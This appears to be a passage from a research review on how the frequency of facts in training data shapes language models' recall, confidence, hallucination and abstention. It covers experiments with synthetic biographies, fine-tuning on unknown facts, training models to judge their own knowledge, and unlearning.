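Reasoning has a clearer benefit for accuracy than for abstention. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall facts they have encoded, but a model has no facts to recall about an invented entity. The two reasoning models in *PhantomBench*, GPT-OSS 20B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, confabulated more than most of the others, although they differ from those models in other ways. When Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS from low to medium reasoning, the share of responses that gave an invented entity a location fell from 80% to 68%. However, only about half of the medium-reasoning responses reached an answer before hitting the length limit. Jung and Gonen excluded the rest, so the drop may come partly from which responses finished.

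Changes between recent models suggest that developers can make a model more or less likely to answer when it is uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Google's newest models hallucinate less than their predecessors. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, attributes part of that model's improvement on Artificial Analysis' overall index to fewer hallucinations, and the model's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1 is 4%.

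Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes a similar trade-off. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Mythos 5 may therefore have been able to answer some of the questions it declined, unless the newer model had learned the answers. Anthropic measured a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public questions. Artificial Analysis measured 43 on the original test for Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards. Differences in how the two organisations ran the test may explain part of that gap.

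### Obscure to people, but perhaps not to the model

None of these question sets records how often a model's training text states the answers. FACTS Parametric, a set described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), comes closest, because Wikipedia must support every answer. Each fact therefore probably appears in a model's training text, but it could appear once or thousands of times. The set's developers also kept only questions that were challenging for models.

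AA-Omniscience likewise selects questions for difficulty. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton. Few people could give the answer, 24.8, but a table that lists it might appear many times in the training text. A model that declines to answer may therefore have been trained on the figure many times and still be unable to recall it.

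## Training experiments that set exposure in advance

Researchers can rarely be certain how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so some invent the facts instead. They make up people, pick each one's birthplace, university and employer at random from lists, write short biographies and train a model on them. They then know exactly how often each person and each fact appeared in the training data. A right answer has to come from the biographies or a lucky guess, because the people exist nowhere else and a randomly chosen birthplace can't be inferred from the rest of the biography.

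### When confident errors appear

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used synthetic biographies to track what a model learned from the start of training. Each of the 64,000 people had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and city of residence. Each time a person appeared in training, a program wrote a new biography with one sentence per attribute, choosing from 20 sentence patterns for each attribute and shuffling the order of the sentences. The researchers tested the model on five other patterns, so it could not answer by repeating a memorised sentence. The model had only 44 million parameters and had seen about 32 biographies of each person by the end of training.

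The model learned in three stages. It first learned how common each answer is overall. Its performance then hit a long plateau, at the level achievable from these frequencies alone. It began to connect people with their own attributes only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears in the same amount of training, so the model seems to require a certain number of biographies per person before it can recall anyone's attributes.

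During the plateau, the model was developing its attention patterns, which control how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. To predict where someone was born, the model has to use the person's name, but early in training it drew mostly on the surrounding words. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. The effect of an exposure therefore depends partly on when in training it happens.

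The researchers also made some people appear more often than others, as happens in real corpora. Moderate unevenness shortened the plateau, probably because the attention patterns the model developed on common people also worked for rare ones. But the model then took longer to learn about the rare people. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as the rest, which works out at about 89 biographies for each celebrity and 11 for each other person. The model was confident and correct about the celebrities but got only about half of the other people's attributes right.

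Zucchet and colleagues looked for confident errors by testing the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Suppose the question is which of 100 subjects someone studied. A model that knows nothing about the person does best to give each subject about a 1% probability. If it gives one subject 50%, it will be wrong about 99 times in 100, and its predictions will score worse than those of a model that had never learned about any individual. The real model's predictions about unseen people fell below this no-knowledge level shortly after the plateau, just as it was learning about the people in its training data.

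The model was still less confident about people it had not seen in training than about those it had. On average, its top answer had a lower probability and its predictions were more spread out. This is direct evidence of a link between exposure and token-probability confidence, because the experiment measures both. Unfamiliar words cannot explain the gap, because the names came from lists of 900 first names and 1,000 surnames, and the model had seen each part of a new name attached to dozens of other people.

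Every biography stated all six attributes, so entity exposure and fact exposure were always equal, and confidence could have followed either. To separate them, the researchers would have had to train the model on, for example, a person's birthplace but never on their university. They suspect that the gap in confidence would narrow with more people, because a new name would be harder to tell apart from the known ones, and real corpora contain far more than 64,000 people.

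### Confidence based on a surname

The attributes in that experiment were unrelated to the names, but in real text they are often related, as when a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built links like this into the invented biographies of 10,000 people. A person's surname determined the attribute with a set probability, and otherwise a program picked it at random. They then tried several ways of detecting wrong answers, including measures based on token probabilities and classifiers trained on internal activity. Some worked well when surnames were unrelated to the attributes, but most worked poorly when the surname determined the attribute 90% of the time.

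They also trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to reply "I don't know" about people missing from the biographies. The models abstained less often on other unseen people when the link with surnames was stronger, and larger models did no better.

With a 90% link, a guess based on the surname would be right at least nine times in ten, even for a person the model had never seen. High confidence in that guess is reasonable, but it comes from exposure to other people with the same surname. Confidence can therefore be well calibrated without tracking exposure to the person, and the wrong answers will look just like the right ones.

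Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-5 and other large models SimpleQA questions. The models stated higher confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently when the Wikipedia articles mentioning the question's entities overlapped more with those mentioning the model's answer. This is weaker evidence than the biographies, because a large overlap may also mean that the true fact appeared more often in the training data.

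### Varying how many facts appear once

Miao and Kearns controlled the monofact rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records that list an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, and then had it generate 10,000 more. Such a model can easily join the start of one true record to the end of another and give a film the wrong year.

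As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly, from almost none to about half. Miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and real text, also rose, so Kalai and Vempala's bound allows false statements to increase more slowly than the monofact rate.

The researchers then fine-tuned four older transformer models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on invented biographies with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models again made fewer false statements, and they also learned faster. Missing facts may not fully explain the drop in false statements, though. Because the training set always contained 10,000 biographies, a lower monofact rate also meant fewer different people, each appearing more often.

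Miao and Kearns also deliberately made some models miscalibrated by giving a random subset of the training examples extra weight. In a bigram model trained on 5,000 records, counting 312 of them one extra time halved the share of false records in some cases. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training reduced false statements by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level, while that of a model trained normally throughout kept improving slowly.

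The effect depended on the type of model and the timing of the extra weight. Extra weight at the end of training helped both T5 models but led the GPT-2 models to make more false statements. Extra weight at the start improved the GPT-2 models by 8–10% but made little difference to false statements in T5. Extra weight at both stages helped none of the models. Today's chat models are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% reduction may be weak evidence about how they would respond.

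Miao and Kearns think that the repeated examples shift probability towards statements the model has learned well, so that it makes fewer uncertain ones. That would change what the model writes without improving its sense of knowing. A model that keeps writing about the same well-learned people will make fewer false statements even if it cannot tell which other people it knows. The experiment sets exposure and measures calibration over everything the model writes, but not confidence in individual answers.

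### Associations that compete

A model may have learned the right fact and still answer wrongly because the question also calls up a stronger association. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model must choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but had no association with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model picks Clapton. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model connects Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart, and that this outweighs the clue about the All-Stars.

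In their account, the odds of the right answer over the wrong one are proportional to a product of two ratios:

(strength of the right association ÷ strength of the wrong one) × (fit of the question to the right association ÷ fit to the wrong one)

Strength is how common an association was in pretraining, and fit is how often the question's wording appeared with that association in pretraining. Suppose the wrong association is four times as strong, but the question fits the right one twice as well. If nothing else affects the odds of the right answer against the wrong one, they are ¼ × 2 = ½, so the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 67% even though it has learned the right fact. The formula assumes that the model has learned both facts, that only two associations matter, and that pretraining frequencies carry over directly to the model's answer probabilities.

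Tong and colleagues tested whether phrases compete in this way with questions about scientists. They selected 91 questions that a Llama model had got wrong, even though separate checks had shown that it knew the relevant facts. In each question, one phrase favoured the right scientist and another favoured the wrong one. They then blanked out one phrase at a time inside the model.

| Phrase blanked out | Right answers |
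|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong scientist | 52.4% |
| An unrelated phrase of the same length | 38.0% |
| The one favouring the right scientist | 15.4% |

Errors of this kind can be hard to detect from the model's uncertainty. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning. On a similar set of questions whose facts the model knew, it separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.518).

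These results show competition but not what makes an association strong. To control that, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. Some sentences linked the person with one of two invented institutions, and the rest stated a neutral fact. At the lowest of five exposure levels, each person appeared twice with each institution. At the highest, a person appeared 28 times with one institution and twice with the other, with the counts reversed for their partner.

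Each test prompt contained short biographies of both people and a question that only one of them fitted. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it could not help the model choose between them. If past exposure still mattered, the model would favour the person it had seen more often with that institution. Tong and colleagues measured how much this preference changed when they swapped one institution for the other. The table gives the change in log-probability per token, averaged over three runs, where zero means the institution made no difference.

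| Sentences with the frequent institution | 2 | 8–9 | 15 | 21–22 | 28 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope is the change between the lowest and highest levels along a straight line fitted to the five points. It was positive in all nine runs, but its size varied greatly between models. At the highest level, swapping the institution changed the relative probability of the two names by about 7% per token in Llama, 26% in Qwen and 76% in Ministral.

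This experiment separates exposure to an entity from exposure to a fact better than the biographies do. Each person appeared in 40 sentences at every level, so entity exposure stayed the same while exposure to one fact rose from 2 sentences to 28. The models' preferences followed exposure to that fact, even though it was irrelevant to the question. If a model's confidence grows in the same way, exposure to an irrelevant fact could make it more confident in a wrong answer.

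Tong and colleagues measured exposure and the models' preference between two names, which can shift without changing the answer. They did not measure the models' confidence. They started with pretrained models and continued training only the last four transformer blocks (the final layers of the network) on 4,000 sentences. The results show that relative exposure can shift preference, but not how large the effect of exposure in pretraining is.

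*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) comes closer to pretraining because its models were trained from scratch on artificial text. The error rate on the rarer fact rose linearly with the logarithm of how much more common the competing fact was, so each tenfold increase in that ratio raised it by about the same amount. The error rate also rose with model size.

### Predicting what a model saw

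*Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (Suslov, 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell from a model's internal activity what the model had been trained on. Suslov invented 2,000 people and fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, on questions and answers about half of them. Training continued until the model correctly answered all 384 questions in a sample from its training set. The names combined 40 first names with 50 surnames, so both halves used the same first names and surnames.

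Suslov then froze the model and trained two small networks, called experts, on its internal activity. The Knowledge Expert takes the activity at the end of a question and predicts whether the question concerns people the model saw in fine-tuning, people it didn't, or both. The Decision Expert also receives the activity at the end of the model's response, along with a summary from the Knowledge Expert. It labels the response "reliable", "questionable" or "no training evidence".

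The Knowledge Expert predicted exposure correctly on 68% of the test questions, compared with 40% for a constant prediction. Most of this success came from questions that state a fact and ask whether it is true, where its accuracy was 81%. On questions that ask the model to supply a fact, its accuracy was only 47%, compared with 39% for a constant prediction. The activity at the end of these questions therefore gave the Knowledge Expert little usable information about exposure.

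The Decision Expert did better, at 74%, while a version given only the text of the question and response scored 55%. But its labels hardly measure reliability. Every response about unseen people was labeled "no training evidence", correct or not, and every response to a mixed question was labeled "questionable". Correctness could affect the label only for questions about seen people, and 798 of those 800 responses were right. So the two experts were predicting almost the same thing, and the Decision Expert had the advantage of access to the response.

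The study therefore measures exposure well but gives almost no evidence on whether a model can tell the facts it recalls from those it has seen and forgotten. It also doesn't measure the model's own confidence, because the predictions come from networks that Suslov added. The reported scores may be somewhat too high, because Suslov used a single random seed and picked the best test results afterwards.

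### Knowing how much there is to recall

Another kind of experiment tests whether a model can tell when it has recalled everything it learned about someone. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote between one and eight diary entries for each of up to 64,000 invented diarists. Each entry was a separate training document with a number and a few details, such as the time of day. The researchers fine-tuned models on all the entries, along with examples of correct answers for 90% of the diarists, then asked the models for all the entries by each remaining diarist. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of entries and no errors in any of them.

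A model that remembered every entry but stopped at a random point would be right about 12.5% of the time. The smallest version of Flan-T5 scored 13% after training on 32,000 diarists. A version of OPT with 125 million parameters scored 92%. In general, the small models produced a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones produced the right number if trained on enough diarists. Accuracy did not fall as the number of entries rose from one to eight.

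When the researchers started an answer at the second entry, large OPT and Pythia models continued from the third, so they had not simply learned to write answers of a certain length. To stop after the fifth entry, a model needs some information that there is no sixth. That information is a sense of knowing that shows in the model's behaviour. Prato and colleagues measured this behaviour, but not the confidence that models state or that their token probabilities indicate. They varied how many different entries a model saw about a person, not how often it saw each one.

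The result may depend heavily on the models' practice. They were trained on tens of thousands of complete answers that ended in the right place, whereas ordinary training seldom shows a model where its knowledge of a person ends. In ordinary training, information about a person is also spread across many documents. Every model did better when Prato and colleagues put all of a diarist's entries into one document than when the entries were in separate documents, so combining scattered information seems to be a difficulty of its own.

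### How far the results carry over

Experiments with small models and artificial text can show that exposure causes a change, but the size of the effect may be quite different in a large model. Biographies written by a program are much tidier than real text. The ones Zucchet and colleagues used repeated the full name in every sentence and always gave all six facts, while real articles switch to "she" or "the chemist" and leave most facts out. The plateau may have a counterpart in real training, since recall in OLMo hardly followed document counts during the first 10,000 steps. But that could also be because the model was still learning the language at that stage.

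Researchers can also control exposure in more realistic training. *Hubble* (2025) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, pretrained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted text. It compares them to study dilution, in which a model memorises the same inserted text less well when the rest of the corpus is larger. The number of mentions a small model needs to learn a fact from a small corpus is therefore a poor guide to how many a commercial model needs.

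In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, replacing a small part of the data with real documents. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they inserted one at random and left out the other. They then compared the resulting model with the public version, whose training was otherwise the same.

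For documents the model had not seen before, a single exposure raised the probability it gave each token by about 2% on average. Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers up to 32 times, and the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. But papers they never inserted also became about 4% more probable per token, which is more than a single exposure added. They attribute this to training on related papers. As with the surname effect, seeing similar text raised the probabilities the model gave to text it had never seen.

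A single exposure was also hard to detect in any one document. The methods that Banaei and colleagues tried had AUROCs within 0.07 of guessing (0.5) when they had no second model for comparison, and the AUROC reached 0.767 when they used the public model for comparison. A model's probabilities can thus contain a trace of exposure that is almost useless without a second model. The experiment measures exposure and the probability of whole documents, not confidence about facts, and a document can become more probable even if the model cannot recall any fact in it.

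## What happens to the sense of knowing when knowledge is changed later

Models keep learning facts after pretraining, when developers fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of examples). Developers also sometimes try to delete what a model has learned about a person. If a model's sense of knowing tracks what it can recall, that sense should get stronger for facts the model gains and weaker for facts it loses.

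### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Researchers suspected early on that fine-tuning could teach models to make things up. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has never read about a man called John Estes. If developers train it to answer that Estes was born in 1987, it has no stored knowledge to use, so it may learn to give a plausible year for anyone it has never read about.

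Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained. They sampled 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none was right, as 36% were. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

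The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best accuracy on separate questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on questions outside the training set. A simple formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy, in percentage points:

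accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

The harm spread to other types of question, though it was smaller there. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The harm was largest in a copy trained only on unknown facts. Early in training, this copy correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that the original model had reliably got right, but by the end it correctly answered 55.8% of them.

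Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learned to answer without support from its stored facts. But damage to those facts would also produce wrong answers, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. They also tested only one model.

The last experiment tested abstention by taking a training set that was half unknown facts and replacing the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. If the model had declined at random, its accuracy on the questions it answered would have stayed at about 43%, so its abstentions reflected what it could recall.

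### What a model does with unfamiliar questions

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for that result. During fine-tuning, a model cannot work out the answer to an unfamiliar question from what it has stored, but it can still reduce its training error by learning which responses usually go with unfamiliar questions. It then gives those responses to new unfamiliar questions.

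Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, some of which the pretrained model could not answer. When the correct answers to these unfamiliar questions were spread evenly across A to D, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions were also spread evenly. When half the correct answers were B and half were C, its predictions shifted towards B and C. On familiar questions, both fine-tuned models favoured the correct answer.

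In a trivia experiment, one version of a model learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, while another learned to say it equally often but to questions picked at random. Only the first version abstained more as the test questions became less familiar. The model therefore had information about familiarity in both cases, but it abstained based on that information only when training had linked unfamiliar questions to "I don't know."

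Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards for its responses, gave a similar result. The model gained 2 points for a right answer to a multiple-choice question and lost 3 for a wrong one. When it also lost 3 points for abstaining, it guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a random guess among four options loses only 1.75 points on average. It abstained on those questions when there was no penalty for doing so.

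Kang and colleagues also trained models to judge whether an answer was true. A model tended to rate new unfamiliar answers as true if the unfamiliar answers in its training were all true, and as false if they were all false. A model's confidence in an unfamiliar claim can therefore come from its fine-tuning examples instead of its exposure to the claim. This affected accuracy when such models supplied the rewards for training another model to write biographies. With a standard judge, 53% of the claims in the biographies were true, compared with 64% with a judge trained to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

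In these experiments, an "unfamiliar" question is one the pretrained model usually failed to answer, so the term describes recall, not exposure. Kang and colleagues leave open what happens with partly familiar questions.

### Separating new facts from the skill of answering

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that after a model learns new facts, the names in the answers to those facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. It also notes that earlier experiments mostly mixed different types of knowledge in training, so it is hard to tell which type causes harm.

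Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by separating facts from the skill of using them. They used adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can train or remove without changing the rest of the model. They first trained one adapter to store every fact the fine-tuning examples would require, then froze it and trained a second to write answers. Finally, they removed the first adapter, leaving the model with its original knowledge and the new skill.

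They trained Llama 3 8B this way on biographies of invented people and tested it on real ones. About 45% of its claims were true, compared with 33% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. When they used the invented biographies but skipped the first adapter, only 15% were true. The gain on short questions was much smaller, from 46.4% to 47.9%.

They also used the method to control exposure, varying how many rewordings of each invented fact the first adapter learned from. They trained the second adapter to answer plainly, say "I think it might be", or say "I don't know", depending on that number. When they asked the model about real entities, its choice among the three roughly followed Wikipedia page views. So the way of expressing doubt that it had learned from controlled exposure carried over, at least in part, to knowledge from pretraining. But the model may have been responding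 to how famous the entity was instead of how often it had seen the particular fact.

### How new facts affect self-judgment

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues measured models' self-judgment before and after fine-tuning. They asked each model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and, like Park and colleagues, used as the score the share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no" that went to "yes". A score above 0.5 counted as a yes. An *illusion* is a yes to a question the model gets wrong, and an *omission* is a no to a question it gets right. They calculated the illusion rate over only the questions the model got wrong, and the omission rate over only those it got right.

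Researchers fine-tuned seven models on trivia and tested them on other trivia questions. In another run, they trained each model on facts and then on judging whether it could answer a question. The table gives the results.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after facts | AUROC before | AUROC after facts | AUROC after facts, then judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.519 | 0.503 | 0.730 |
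| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.529 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.724 | 0.682 | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.735 |

Training on facts raised accuracy in all seven models but lowered the AUROC of self-judgment in six. Five of the six drops were small, between 0.016 and 0.042, and the two smallest models had little ability to judge themselves before the training. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-3B fell by 0.220, almost to the level of guessing.

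The errors changed in opposite directions in the two models. Qwen2.5-7B became too cautious, with illusions falling from 51% to 36% and omissions rising from 20% to 39%. In the 14-billion-parameter model, illusions rose from 50% to 59% and omissions fell from 19% to 15%.

Because the test questions were not in the training set, the higher accuracy probably comes mostly from better use of facts the models already had. A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B also tested the 5,000 questions used in training. Accuracy on them rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, while AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. The model now answered yes to almost everything, which was right for most of the trained questions but did not separate the facts it had learned from those it had not. On 1,000 other questions, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 54.6% and AUROC from 0.688 to 0.519. The harm to this one model's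 self-judgment on new questions thus ranged from slight to severe, depending on how it was trained.

Editing facts directly into a model's weights had a weaker effect than ordinary training. Fu and colleagues used a method called MEMIT to edit in 200 facts. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64.0%, and AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. The starting AUROC is very imprecise because the model had answered only seven of the 200 questions correctly. On other questions, AUROC fell from 0.726 to 0.709.

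### Where the judgment forms in the network

A model's judgment of what it knows can differ from what it actually knows, possibly because the two depend on different parts of the network. To locate the judgment, Fu and colleagues scrambled the words that name a question's subject, which disrupts the model's yes-or-no answer about whether it knows. They then restored the model's original internal activity one layer at a time and recorded which layers brought the answer back.

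In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovery peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 of 28 across six wordings of the question. Earlier work with the same technique had located stored facts in the middle layers, around a third of the way through. The fine-tuning results were consistent with this difference, since training on facts mostly changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgment mostly changed the late ones.

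This fits the model first retrieving information about the subject and later forming a judgment from it. New facts could then change the information without changing the judgment. But the late layers may simply be where the model prepares to say yes or no. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the late signal appeared whether the model's answer was right or wrong. Fu and colleagues caution that the location depends on the prompt and on which activity the experimenter restores.

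### Retraining the judgment along with the facts

Their remedy has three steps:

1. **Correct only the wrong words.** The model writes 32 responses to each question. Where it names the wrong answer, the researchers replace that name and leave the rest as it was. If the model writes that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, they change the name to Jane Austen and train the model only on the answer. They save copies of the model along the way.
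2. **Train the judgment on all the saved copies.** For each copy, they record which questions it answers correctly. A separate adapter then learns to say yes or no for every copy. The right judgment for a question can change from no to yes as the model learns the answer, so memorising one judgment per question is not enough.
3. **Reward judgments and answers together.** The model reasons briefly, says yes or no, and then gives either an answer or an explanation of why it cannot answer. If the question is one it can answer, a yes with a right answer earns 2 points and a no costs 1. If it is one it cannot answer, a no with a valid explanation earns 0.5 and a yes with a wrong answer costs 2.

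The results for Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 questions outside the training set were as follows:

| Stage | Accuracy | AUROC | Illusions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After step 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After step 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After step 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

The final model reached 96.1% accuracy on the trained questions, a gain of about 1,400 right answers. It could still separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well there, with an AUROC of 0.817. But it output "yes" for 43% of the new questions it got wrong.

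Most of the improvement in AUROC comes from step 2. Correcting only the wrong words still harmed self-judgment, though less than ordinary fine-tuning did. The final AUROC of 0.809 is not unusually high, since an existing method called EliCal reached 0.810 on the original model with no new facts, though accuracy there was 62.2%. After step 1, EliCal reached only 0.618, far below the new method, but this version of EliCal had received only a small amount of training.

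A test with three rounds of new facts gives clearer evidence that self-judgment goes out of date. When the researchers trained the judgment adapter only after the first round, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 by the third round, and illusions rose from 45.5% to 75.2%. Retraining it each round kept AUROC near 0.80 and reduced illusions to 19.5%. The old adapter still ranked questions reasonably well but gave far too many yes judgments.

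The repair also seems to require that a model already have some sense of what it knows. Two Llama 2 models began with an AUROC near 0.52, where 0.50 is chance, and training on judgment left them at 0.50, although they learned to answer more questions.

### What the repaired judgment responds to

A better AUROC does not show that the judgment comes from checking a stored fact. Fu and colleagues selected 1,149 questions on which all 16 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. The average yes score was 0.41 when the answers varied most and 0.81 when the model nearly always gave the same one, though the last group had only 31 questions.

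They also placed short pieces of text before 1,460 questions, after removing any text that contained the answer:

| Text before the question | Average yes score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 42.4% |
| Related words | 0.674 | 47.8% |
| True related sentences | 0.677 | 51.0% |
| False related sentences | 0.772 | 39.7% |

Unrelated words made the model far less sure, though its accuracy rose slightly. False sentences about the topic made it most sure and least accurate. Since the questions and the model's training were the same in every row, exposure cannot explain these differences. They resemble Koriat's finding that people feel surer when more comes to mind, whether or not it is right. Fu and colleagues did not run the same test on the original model, so this sensitivity could come from pretraining or from the repair.

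Relevant content can also make the judgment more accurate. On 440 mathematics problems, AUROC rose from 0.60 when the model saw only the problem to 0.91 when it had written out its full reasoning.

### Training self-judgment by trial and error

Park and colleagues trained models to judge their own knowledge without first working out which questions each model could answer. Their method, ESMA, makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights. Each copy answers a question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows the answer. A copy earns 2 points if it answers correctly and says it knows, 1 point if it says it doesn't know, whether or not its answer was right, and no points if it answers wrongly and says it knows. The method then updates the model's weights in the direction of the changes that scored best. A model cannot gain by answering wrongly on purpose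 and then claiming ignorance, because a right answer earns at least as much.

In five open models, *d′*, which measures how well claims to know separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. The models also improved when they could reply "I don't know" instead of answering, a format they had not practised. Qwen2.5-3B's choice to answer or abstain matched its ability to answer on 78% of questions, up from 60%.

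They also tested whether the skill extends to facts added later. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of a set of questions about fictional events, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52% but left *d′* at 0.20. They then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. On the fictional questions, *d′* rose to 0.65 while accuracy barely changed, at 51%. Self-judgment learned on old facts thus carried over to new ones, though *d′* remained below the 0.93 the model reached on trivia.

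Park and colleagues argue that familiarity cannot explain this, because the events are fictional. That rules out familiarity from pretraining, but fine-tuning could have made some of the fictional names familiar. To rule that out, they would need to train a model on one fact about a fictional event and ask it about another.

ESMA training took place after the model had learned the new facts, so it shows that training can improve a model's judgment of what it already knows. The three-round experiment by Fu and colleagues added facts after the judgment training, and the model's judgment drifted unless they retrained it.

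### Making a model treat a person as unknown

Unlearning is the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, often for privacy. The usual methods make the right answers less probable. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) instead changed whether the model recognises the person whose information is to be removed.

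They used recognition features, which are patterns in a model's internal activity that tend to appear either for people it knows or for people it does not. To make a model forget Stephen King, they trained it on only his name, teaching it to weaken the "known" features and strengthen the "unknown" ones on the name's last token.

Across 100 people, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions and other probes about the target person fell from 81.1% to 46.8%. Its accuracy about other people hardly changed, from 83.9% to 83.5%. Methods that made the right words less probable left at least 65.5% of the target knowledge accessible under the same limit on damage to other knowledge. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy about the target person fell from 80.1% to 57.1%.

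Changing how a model responds to a name can therefore make it much worse at recalling facts about the person. But Llama still answered 56.3% of the adversarial prompts, which try to get around the unlearning, compared with 37.9% of plain questions, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

The researchers also looked for traces of the knowledge inside the model. They converted the activity at the end of the person's name into the 50 words it most strongly suggested, then counted how many related to that person. In models trained to make the right words less probable, this count hardly changed even after they stopped giving right answers. After the new method it fell sharply, especially in the middle and later layers. But this test examines the same position that the training altered, so it could miss facts the model can still reach in other ways, such as through a question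 that identifies the person only as the author of *The Shining*.

### Frequent facts are harder to remove

If models remember facts more strongly when they see them more often, common facts should be harder to unlearn. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies, about a sixth of which appeared ten times as often as the rest. They then trained the models to stop answering questions about either the people whose biographies appeared more often or those whose biographies appeared less often.

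In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the researchers gave it the start of a biography to complete, it kept about 20 percentage points more of its accuracy on the common people than on the other group. In larger models, the gap between answering questions and completing biographies was wider. Because the common people's whole biographies appeared more often, the experiment does not separate exposure to a person from exposure to a fact.

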